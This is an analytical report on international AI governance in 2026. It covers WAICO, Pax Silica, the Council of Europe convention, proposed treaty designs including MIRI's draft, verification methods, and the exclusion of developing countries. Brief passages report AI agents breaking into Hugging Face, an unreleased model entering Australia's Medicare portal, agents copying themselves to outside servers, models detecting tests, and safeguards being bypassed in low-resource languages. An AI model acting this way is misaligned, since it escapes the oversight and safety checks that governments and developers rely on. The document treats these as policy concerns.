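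The Business Times' *Waico* says people in the West tend to dismiss the organisation's founding as a show. Xinhua's headline lends that view some support, because it credited all mankind with an organisation of 29 states. Adding another body also does little to reduce the fragmentation that the Economic Daily complains about. Some members have commercial aims. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said taking part would help sell Russian technology abroad.

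The Business Times thinks dismissing WAICO is a mistake, because it could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. This seems right, since if officials train on Chinese systems and their governments then adopt compatible standards, those governments will find it easier to keep buying Chinese products. Developing countries will have a voice in WAICO only to the extent that they can change the standards, and the voting and funding rules will be the first good evidence of whether they can.

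Pax Silica is easier to defend as a way to secure supplies. During the Iran war, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks, and companies far from the fighting worried about deliveries. A country that depends on one supplier for a mineral, or one route for its chips, has good reason to look for a second. At the signing in Washington, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, spoke of technology as a secure base for citizens.

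Pax Silica also resembles a bloc. The San Francisco signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and want to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors". Helberg told the Financial Times that the initiative would help shape an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact. He criticised the compact for encouraging countries to duplicate each other's investments in the name of digital sovereignty.

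His partners do not seem to share all of that aim. In February, US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN Scientific Panel despite Washington's objection, and several of them still joined Pax Silica in June. They appear to want both secure supplies from the United States and a working UN process. For most members, then, Pax Silica is a supply arrangement described in the language of a bloc, though tighter rules on sensitive technology could change that.

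### Does either make frontier AI safer?

WAICO has safety among its aims, but none of the functions governments have announced would let it test a frontier model or require a company to report an incident. In November the Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South. That could improve safety indirectly if the training covers testing AI systems as well as using them.

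WAICO's membership is the larger limit. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, and it can already regulate them at home. A strict WAICO safety standard would not cover any American laboratory. If China were willing, the standard might still be useful as a public promise to other governments about how Chinese companies will behave.

Pax Silica includes the United States and has a proposed working group on "SI security and resilience". But its members are mainly concerned with people stealing, diverting or sabotaging technology, which is a different problem from a model breaking into servers on its own. The only overlap is that protecting advanced models from theft also keeps them away from people who would remove their safeguards. Otherwise, the AI Opportunity statement works against controls on such models, because its signatories favour lighter regulation.

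Pax Pass may matter more for safety than its designers intend. To speed up shipments, it has to record where semiconductors come from and who is handling them. Inspectors would need similar records to check compliance with any future agreement that limits large training runs. But because Pax Pass is a system for willing traders in friendly ports, it would miss smuggled chips and chips made in China.

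## Treaties and agencies, existing and proposed

WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation. The only treaty so far with rules for AI systems themselves is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is still not in force. Anything stronger exists only as a proposal, and most proposals are modelled on an older body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or CERN.

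### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Governments that join its AI convention must make sure that people develop and use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) places duties on governments and mostly lets them choose how to meet them. They must have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use "where appropriate". If an AI system is used in deciding to end someone's disability benefit, for example, that person should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and should have an authority to complain to. Each government must also consider whether to ban particular uses, though it need not ban any.

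An independent body in each country oversees compliance. Internationally, a government answers only to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all members that have ratified. Each government reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Any government can leave with three to four months' notice.

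The convention does not cover defence, and governments may also leave out AI activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption a "blanket exemption" that applies whatever kind of entity does the work, which presumably includes a company under contract to an intelligence agency. Such work must still comply with international human rights law, so "blanket" is slightly too strong, but governments need not report on it to the conference.

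The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption might cover the unreleased model that got into Australia's Medicare portal, though lawyers could argue for years over whether it interfered with anyone's rights. Even for exempt research, members must exchange information about significant risks "as appropriate". Australia could not rely on that duty because, although it took part in the drafting, it has not signed the convention.

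### The choice about private companies

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, and the Council of Europe's AI convention gives governments a choice about how to deal with them (European Commission, 2025). The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each government must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the treatment of companies to the setting in which states negotiated. The United States, which took part as an observer, reportedly wanted a treaty for public bodies only.

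Three signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention have declared how they will handle companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, which it had already passed. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name them.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the convention's effect. Companies are not strictly exempt, because governments must still address the risks companies create, but this duty may make little difference in practice. A government could cite a voluntary industry code as an appropriate measure and do nothing more unless the conference objected.

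### Why the convention is not in force

The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, ratify it. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Unless more members sign, those three must come from the 15 that already have, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

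Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article about work by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. First, ratifying can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules, while signing requires none of these. Second, ratification would also bring the Conference of the Parties into being, and some governments may not want a forum monitoring how they apply the text. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mainly signals support. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but that purpose is so general that the obligation rules out very little.

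The first reason may be a sufficient explanation. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications and took 31 months to enter into force, in 2004. About 80 states have since joined it. At the same pace, the AI convention would enter into force in the spring of 2027.

Countries that took no part in the drafting, including China, India and every African state, cannot sign the convention. After it enters into force, the Council of Europe can invite them to join, but only if all existing members agree.

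### Matching institutions to functions

Advocates of stronger arrangements often propose an agency modeled on a well-known one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) instead starts with the functions that governments might need and matches an institution to each.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper, describes four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific agreement about AI's opportunities and risks, a role close to that of today's UN Scientific Panel. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. A third body would develop advanced AI, or secure access to it, for countries that would otherwise go without. The fourth would give safety researchers computing power and access to models.

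One agency could take on several of these functions, but some of them conflict. An inspector that also distributes AI has a reason to be lenient with its customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had a similar problem since 1957, because its founders assigned it both to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work. Albanese has similarly called for a pact modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT).

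Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the sites that handle it. IAEA inspectors compare the records with the material, using seals, cameras and samples. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. In an AI version, states would declare their large data centres, their stocks of advanced chips and their biggest training runs. Inspectors would visit to check the declarations, and a serious breach would go to the Security Council.

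Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, which produce the most capable models, and either country could veto Security Council action against itself.

Inspectors can also miss secret weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running one, partly at a site they visited regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for activities a state has not declared. AI negotiators could include similar powers from the start, though inspections would then intrude more on company laboratories.

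### Can inspectors count chips as they count plutonium?

Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because a bomb requires a physical material that is hard to make. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could build a bomb, and that figure does not shrink from year to year.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
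| Source | A small number of reactors and specialised plants | A few factories, mostly in Taiwan | Any sufficiently large group of chips |
| How to measure it | By weight and radiation | By count, serial number and location | No physical quantity; it is a file |
| Amount that matters | Kilograms, nearly constant | Thousands for frontier training, fewer each year | One copy |
| Peaceful use | Limited, at known sites | Almost everything that AI companies do | The same |

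AI chips most resemble nuclear material when they are made, because a few companies make them and could record every one. The resemblance is weaker once the chips are in use. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium has little doubt about what it could be for, but the same rack of chips can run a model that answers customers' questions and train a new model on the same day.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company could match today's result in two years with a ninth of the computation. An inspectorate that watched only the largest sites would therefore see less and less of what it was meant to control.

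A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites, so counting such sites is a practical way to monitor very large training runs today. It reveals little about small runs, and it comes too late if someone has already copied a model.

### Certifying countries, as in aviation

International oversight can work without foreign inspectors entering a company's laboratory. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its own airlines and airports. Governments can act on weak results. The United States makes its own assessments against the agency's standards and stops the airlines of any country that fails from opening new routes to US airports.

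*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, while each government would license and inspect its own companies. To be certified, a state would submit its laws and its regulator to an audit. If the state failed, certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from there, and they could also stop selling it chips.

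This design protects trade secrets and gives countries a commercial reason to join. It would probably work well on a middle-sized producer that needs foreign customers and foreign chips. But if the United States failed its audit, few governments would cut their hospitals and banks off from American models, and the negotiators would all know this.

The audits would also need a standard. Aviation rules grew out of decades of crash investigations, whereas AI companies still largely design the safety tests for their own models. Customs officers would struggle too, because they couldn't tell from a car whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

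### A joint laboratory like CERN

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. In an AI version, states would contribute money, researchers and chips to a common laboratory. Rival countries would check each other's compliance largely by having their staff work on the same systems, and a government that broke the rules could lose access to the results.

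*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the strictest proposal. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium everywhere else. MAGIC would therefore need inspectors like the IAEA's as well as a laboratory.

Without a moratorium, a joint laboratory would be another competitor, and probably a poorly funded one. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, a small fraction of the AI investment that Macron announced for France. Under a moratorium, the laboratory's managers would control a technology that nobody else was allowed to build, and member states would have to trust them and each other with it.

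CERN also publishes its results and rules out military work. A frontier AI laboratory could not be so open, because anyone who got hold of a model could run it and remove its safeguards. Ho and colleagues favoured a more modest idea, a separate institution that would do only safety research. Rivals could share most of that work without arming each other. The institution's researchers would still depend on companies for access to the newest models.

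### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments tackled damage to the ozone layer in two steps. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting the chemicals responsible and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims and report on their policies, and a conference of the parties reviews the reports. Later protocols on particular subjects can add hard limits, inspections and penalties, and a smaller group of states can join these first. A government that misses its early duties would usually face no more than criticism.

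The risk is that the second step never happens. The Council of Europe's drafters expected "further instruments" to follow their convention, and the convention's conference may propose additions. But the conference cannot meet until the convention is in force, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The second step can also take years. The parties to the 1992 climate convention agreed on binding emission targets for richer countries in 1997, and those targets took effect only in 2005.

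Ozone was also an unusually favourable case because a few companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated, but a company told to stop training a larger model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

### A treaty triggered by danger signs

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. A conditional treaty would list that evidence in advance, along with what each state must do if it appears. A sceptical government would expect to give up little by signing, because it thinks the condition will never be met.

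*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes combining a condition of this kind with routine audits. Developers whose training runs passed a threshold of computing power would have their models, information security and management practices audited. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

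The unfinished work of the Seoul ministers suggests that it is hard to agree on which warning signs should trigger action. Members of the UN Scientific Panel drew different lessons even from a real incident, the Hugging Face attack. A usable trigger would have to be narrow and observable, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server without permission. A vaguer one, such as "unacceptable risk", makes it easier for a government to defend its own company. The red lines campaign asks governments for narrow, observable limits.

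A danger sign may stay hidden if a model can detect that it is being tested. A conditional treaty also needs its inspectors and legal powers in place before the trigger. If governments start setting these up only after a danger sign appears, the treaty loses its main advantage.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025 their team published a draft treaty, which is the most detailed of the proposals here and by far the most demanding.

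#### Limits and inspections

The draft sets limits on training by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** states ban the training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much, so the limit lies below what companies had already done.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer must submit its code, data and plans in advance, and may use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval.
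- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. To slow evasion, states would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would need about four years to reach the upper limit but only about two weeks to reach the reporting threshold. A small team could therefore carry out runs that it should report, using chips that no one monitors.

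The most contentious part of the draft is its ban on some research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The draft includes the ban because chip limits alone would not last if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. In a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit would match one done at the upper limit today. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find violations, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

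#### Who decides, and what follows a breach

A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. A technical body under the council would track chips and could change the limits for 30 days in an urgent case. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. A state or company that persisted would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then other governments could act to disrupt its work.

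The council must approve surprise inspections, and both members must agree to its decisions. As the article is worded, either member could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The drafters partly address this by having each country also verify with its own satellites and spies. Other countries would have no vote on the rules, yet a university in Kenya, for example, could need written permission from Washington and Beijing for a medium-sized training run.

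The draft also lets people keep using existing models, which may now be its weakest assumption. Scher and colleagues wrote that if an existing model could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not cause a catastrophe, but running them was enough to cause damage. An agreement that covers only training becomes less adequate with each new generation of models.

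Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They offer the numbers as guesses and propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Much of the design would be useful even to readers who disagree with them about extinction, since a treaty with looser limits would need the same chip records and inspectors.

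### What verification can and cannot do yet

All but the mildest of these proposals depend on verification, which means checking that other parties are keeping the agreement. States are more willing to accept limits when they can catch a rival cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and a way to evade each. Some, such as satellite images and monitoring of energy use, need no cooperation from the suspected state, while others, such as data centre inspections and special features in the chips, need its consent.

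*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, combined so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. The layers are security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale training this way, but that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker.

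The research leaves several gaps:

- **Telling training from use.** An inspector must find out what the chips are doing without seeing the company's model or its customers' data. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.
- **Trusting the chip.** A chip that reports on its own activity is useful only if its owner cannot tamper with it, and states with skilled engineers would try.
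- **Finding old chips.** Companies have already sold large numbers of chips with no record of where they are now. A rule for new ones would leave these out.
- **Spreading the work.** Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, and training distributed over many sites, could make verification much harder.

Engineers could close the first two gaps with enough money and time. The last gap grows as AI research advances, so governments have reason to hurry, but any system they build will need to be updated regularly.

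Governments could start by developing the tools to verify an AI treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated verification programme in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already work on nuclear monitoring, with help from Nvidia on the chips. The programme would not commit the US to any treaty. Scher and Thiergart argue that good verification tools can prompt an agreement, and say this has happened before. Such tools would also answer politicians who dismiss a deal as impossible to check.

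### A narrow first agreement or a broad one

A first treaty would be easier to agree on if it covered very little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements to the UN Security Council in September 2026. The usual example is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. No major government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, and none would have to give up its lead in AI to agree to the ban.

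The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop or make biological weapons by any means, including AI. A new agreement would therefore have to add duties for AI developers, such as testing each model for dangerous biological knowledge, keeping safeguards in place and reporting serious attempts at misuse. It could also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers.

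The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a treaty's narrow subject does not make cheating easy to detect, especially when the work fits into an ordinary laboratory. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. AI developers' duties would be easier to check than the absence of a secret weapon, because outside testers can try to get forbidden answers from a model. If anyone can download the model, however, users can remove the safeguards after the test.

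Supporters of a broad treaty argue that a ban on one use would not address the main danger, an agent that pursues its own goals, and that ministers could present such a ban as proof that they had dealt with AI. Supporters also doubt that there is time for a series of small treaties. Even at the slower pace that the UN Scientific Panel reported, the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow about twentyfold in 31 months, the time the cybercrime convention took to enter into force.

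That argument shows why a narrow treaty would not be enough, but a broad one needs the support of the states it is meant to restrain. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* expresses doubt that UN talks will produce a binding AI treaty and compares the talks to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

On balance, the case for starting with a narrow agreement is stronger, if that agreement creates something a later one can use. Shared incident reports and agreed tests for biological risk would meet that condition, because inspectors would need both for a wider treaty, but a bare promise not to misuse AI would not. Even MIRI's drafters want to begin with smaller steps.

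The first nuclear test ban followed a similar logic. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed five years later.

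## Unequal participation

The draft agreement on superintelligence would give only two governments a vote. Most other governments already have little influence over AI diplomacy, although hosts now invite them to far more meetings than in 2023. An invitation helps only if a government can afford to send a delegate and that delegate can follow a technical discussion. Even a well-prepared delegate may not change the result.

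### How the UN counted 118 absent countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which found that 118 countries were in none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by GPAI ministers, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. A country counted as involved if its own government had endorsed the relevant text, and membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough.

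The 118 countries include 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one is in the Eastern European group, and none is in the group made up of Western Europe and other mostly rich countries.

According to the report, seven countries were in all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have been in all of them. The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is more informative, because endorsing any one of the seven texts would have removed a country from that count.

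A recount today would find fewer than 118 countries outside every initiative. The New Delhi Declaration has more signatories than any text in the UN's sample. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries' governments, praised the New Delhi summit in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) for showing how to bring those countries' priorities into global talks. Thirteen African and 15 Asian governments have signed WAICO's agreement, but the UN count found only six African and ten Asia-Pacific countries in any initiative, so at least 12 of the 118 must have joined WAICO.

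### Getting to Geneva

The UN invited all 193 member states to the Global Dialogue, and 30 sent no delegation. Cost probably kept some away. Governments take part through their UN missions, so a country with an office in Geneva saves on airfares, but it still has to fly in its ministers and AI specialists.

The UN General Assembly had only encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries. In April 2026, three months before the session, the Group of 77 and China asked the organisers what this had achieved. Uruguay made the request for the bloc in New York, in the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).

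The United Nations' *FAQ* lists four organisations that helped with travel: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. Only one is a government body, and none is an AI company. The Assembly wanted contributions to be public, but the list gives neither the amounts nor the number of people who travelled.

Some of this help was for campaigners and researchers, not officials. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* reports that the German foundation offered civil society experts international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva. That is enough for a two-day meeting, but a ministry without a travel budget could not apply.

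Visas are another obstacle. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the secretariat to help participants get visas, especially people from the global South. The coalitions did not report how many visas were refused, so it is hard to say how many people missed the meeting for this reason.

Attendance from poorer countries can be high. At the ITU's separate AI Governance Dialogue in 2025, 76 per cent of the more than 9,000 participants came from developing countries, according to the host (Digital Watch, *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*, 2025). But the meeting ended in a statement that represented only its two chairs.

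### Following a technical discussion

Many governments have few people who could prepare a delegate. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of UN members, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

A strategy is only a rough sign of expertise. Some countries have published one without a plan for carrying it out, and a government without one may still employ a good negotiator. But the UN Secretary-General's report also sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, and countries in the lowest tier have minimal expertise anywhere in government. The report doesn't say that countries can take part effectively in international talks on AI governance until it describes the next tier up.

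The programme in Geneva made it harder for small delegations to take part. The Scientific Panel had an hour to present its report, and the Group of 77 had warned in April that the allotted time might be too short for a proper exchange with the experts. The Group also asked whether there would be interpretation, which matters a great deal to delegates who can read an English text slowly but cannot argue about model evaluations in English.

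Speaking time was also scarce. Governments had two hours of plenary on the first day, enough for 40 three-minute statements, but 163 delegations attended. In the thematic sessions, governments and other participants had to register in advance to speak, according to a United Nations transcript. This kept the meeting orderly but made it hard for delegates to respond to unexpected points.

### Computing power and influence

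Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta report for the Global Network Initiative that more than half of the written submissions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa. The regions with the most excluded countries were therefore well represented by number of submissions. The organisers used the submissions to shape the agenda, but nobody had to accept the proposals in them.

Influence over AI depends largely on who controls the hardware. Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN Scientific Panel, report that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. That leaves about 10 per cent for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

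The panel's figure covers only the largest clusters of AI chips and does not show who uses them, so a hospital in Nairobi that rents time on an American computer doesn't appear in it. The figure is a good guide to where companies can train frontier models, but not to where people benefit from them. On ownership, CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes two civil society coalitions as saying that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity.

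Renting access to AI is useful, but someone else can withdraw that access, as the US government's order to Anthropic in June showed. Countries that spoke for three minutes in Geneva had no more say in that decision than countries that did not attend.

### What the Group of 77 asked for and got

The Group of 77 deals with some of these problems by having its 134 member countries agree on a position, which one of them presents. A mission with two diplomats therefore does not have to write its own.

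Comparing the Group's April requests with the July programme gives a rough measure of its influence.

| Request or question in April | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| No overlapping sessions, because many delegations are small | Two thematic sessions met at the same time |
| A longer plenary for governments, in one block | The plenary ran over two days and time was still short |
| Travel support | Four contributors, amounts not given |
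| More on finance, including a global fund for AI | Guterres argued for the fund |
| A place for AI's environmental effects | No thematic session of its own; Guterres promoted an initiative on environmental transparency |
| Chances to form partnerships or make pledges | An online hub listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives |

The co-chairs could not have met both of the first two requests in full, because Resolution 79/325, which the Group had accepted, limits the meeting to two days. A longer plenary leaves less time to hold the other sessions one after another. The two sessions that overlapped covered much of what the Group cared about most.

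The Group had more success on substance. Its statement in Geneva said the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology", not just access to it, and the co-chairs reached almost the same conclusion in their summary. Developing countries had already won a larger concession in the resolution, which makes development the Dialogue's purpose and reserves one of the two chairs for them. These changes to wording and procedure have not yet changed who pays.

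Speaking as one bloc has drawbacks because the members' interests differ. The members include Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which can buy advanced chips in quantity, as well as countries with unreliable electricity. China is not formally a member but associates itself with the Group's statements. In Geneva the Group said that AI governance would fail if only those with "the greatest technological capabilities" shaped it, although China, one of the two countries that best fit this description, was a party to the text. China's ambassador made a similar case for capacity building the same day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). China would benefit if developing countries directed their complaints about concentration only at the United States.

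### Why capacity comes before safety

The Group's statements suggest that governments favored capacity building in the consultations for some reason other than indifference to danger.

In the Group's Geneva statement, Uruguay's delegate called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The delegate said AI could improve health care and farming, but only where countries had the infrastructure, finance and skills to use it. The Group also endorsed human oversight, transparency and safeguards against discrimination, and said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can apply them.

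The Group also raised risks that get less attention in Washington or London. In April it asked for discussion of AI's effects on jobs, the energy and water that data centres consume, the mining of critical minerals and the accountability of technology platforms.

South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries could become locked into foreign AI systems, including some that companies have trained on those countries' own data. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), African participants at the ITU's 2025 meeting called inclusion "existential" and wanted home-grown systems and regional cooperation. The continental AI strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024 also puts development first.

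Weak capacity can make AI less safe. Participants at a meeting in Geneva on 8 July heard that people can use prompts to get past a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. A safety test in English would not reveal this. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) adds that failures are harder to detect where institutions are weak. A government without trained staff, for example, would probably miss them.

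Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, are more critical of putting capacity first. They think the UN assumes that more access to AI is always good, and so avoids asking who profits from it and whether it works in development projects. This is a fair criticism of any programme that mainly provides chatbot subscriptions. It applies less to the Group's full list, which includes universities, regulators and public administrations, partly because a competent regulator can decide that a country is better off without a particular system.

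Capacity building does little, however, about an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. A well-staffed ministry in Accra might recognise an attack by such an agent sooner, but could not prevent it. The Group's statements barely mention this danger, so the criticism that they neglect safety is partly fair on this point.

### Companies and civil society

The UN treats both companies and civil society as "stakeholders". Both could send written comments, register to speak and help chair the thematic sessions in Geneva. Civil society made more submissions than any other group.

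Companies have other ways to be heard. Chief executives had lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian, and the ITU's new commission includes both executives and presidents. A company can also decide on its own to delay a model or publish a test, which gives governments a practical reason to seek it out. A charity that documents harm from a welfare algorithm can rely only on its evidence and whatever publicity it can get.

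After Geneva, the five coalitions complained that there had been few chances to talk directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were under-represented. They also asked the secretariat to confirm speakers clearly and to stop changing panels at short notice. At the 8 July meeting, which civil society groups co-hosted, only 19 of the 180 people present represented governments. Participants said that multilateral forums had not shown how outside contributions affect their results.

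The two sides sometimes agree. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says, much as the Group of 77 does, that "access to technology alone is not enough". But companies that sell computing power and training have a commercial interest in that conclusion, so governments should expect their advice to favour spending on both over stricter liability.

Giving every charity a seat would not solve the problem, because civil society groups are unelected too, and those with an office in Geneva may not speak for people in rural Bolivia. It would help more if the co-chairs published which proposals they used and why they left others out. That would cost little and apply equally to companies.

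### Remedies and their results

Travel support is the easiest remedy to organise. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which ran the call for applicants with the Dialogue's secretariat, is already collecting contributions for the 2027 meeting in New York. Because contributions are voluntary, a delegation from a poor country can't know a year ahead whether it will be able to attend, which makes it hard to keep the same negotiator on the subject.

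Training is meant to help delegates once they arrive. China has promised thousands of places on courses, and the UN is backing a network of national training and research centres. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Neither scheme has reported whether its graduates negotiate better. The Group of 77 wants to go beyond "isolated training activities" and build lasting institutions. This seems right, since a trained official may soon leave for a better-paid job in industry.

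Countries could also share technical staff. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the Tech Global Institute, a policy group, proposed regional units to audit AI systems. In *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for funding for regional testing centres and for evaluations in more languages. Ten small countries that cannot each afford a testing team might afford one together, and its engineers could brief all ten delegations before a negotiation. Of all these ideas, sharing staff would do the most to help governments follow a technical text, but it is so far only a proposal.

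Aneja and Gupta go further and propose giving regional meetings a permanent role in setting the Dialogue's priorities. A regional position is likely to be more specific than one that has to suit all 134 members of the Group of 77. Reaching one would also take more meetings, and small missions already struggle to staff the existing ones.

#### The proposed global fund

The largest proposal is a global fund for AI, which the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". In the Global Digital Compact, governments then asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund capacity building. He did so in July 2025. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this milestone as "Completed" because it required him to submit a report.

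The report aims for every country to have a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It suggests that the least advanced countries have a small amount of computing power locally and rent cloud services for the rest of their needs. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this because the returns are too low, so the money would have to come mainly from aid, charity or the countries' own taxes.

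In February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He named no donors. In July he had still not presented recommendations for the fund, but he promised to do so soon.

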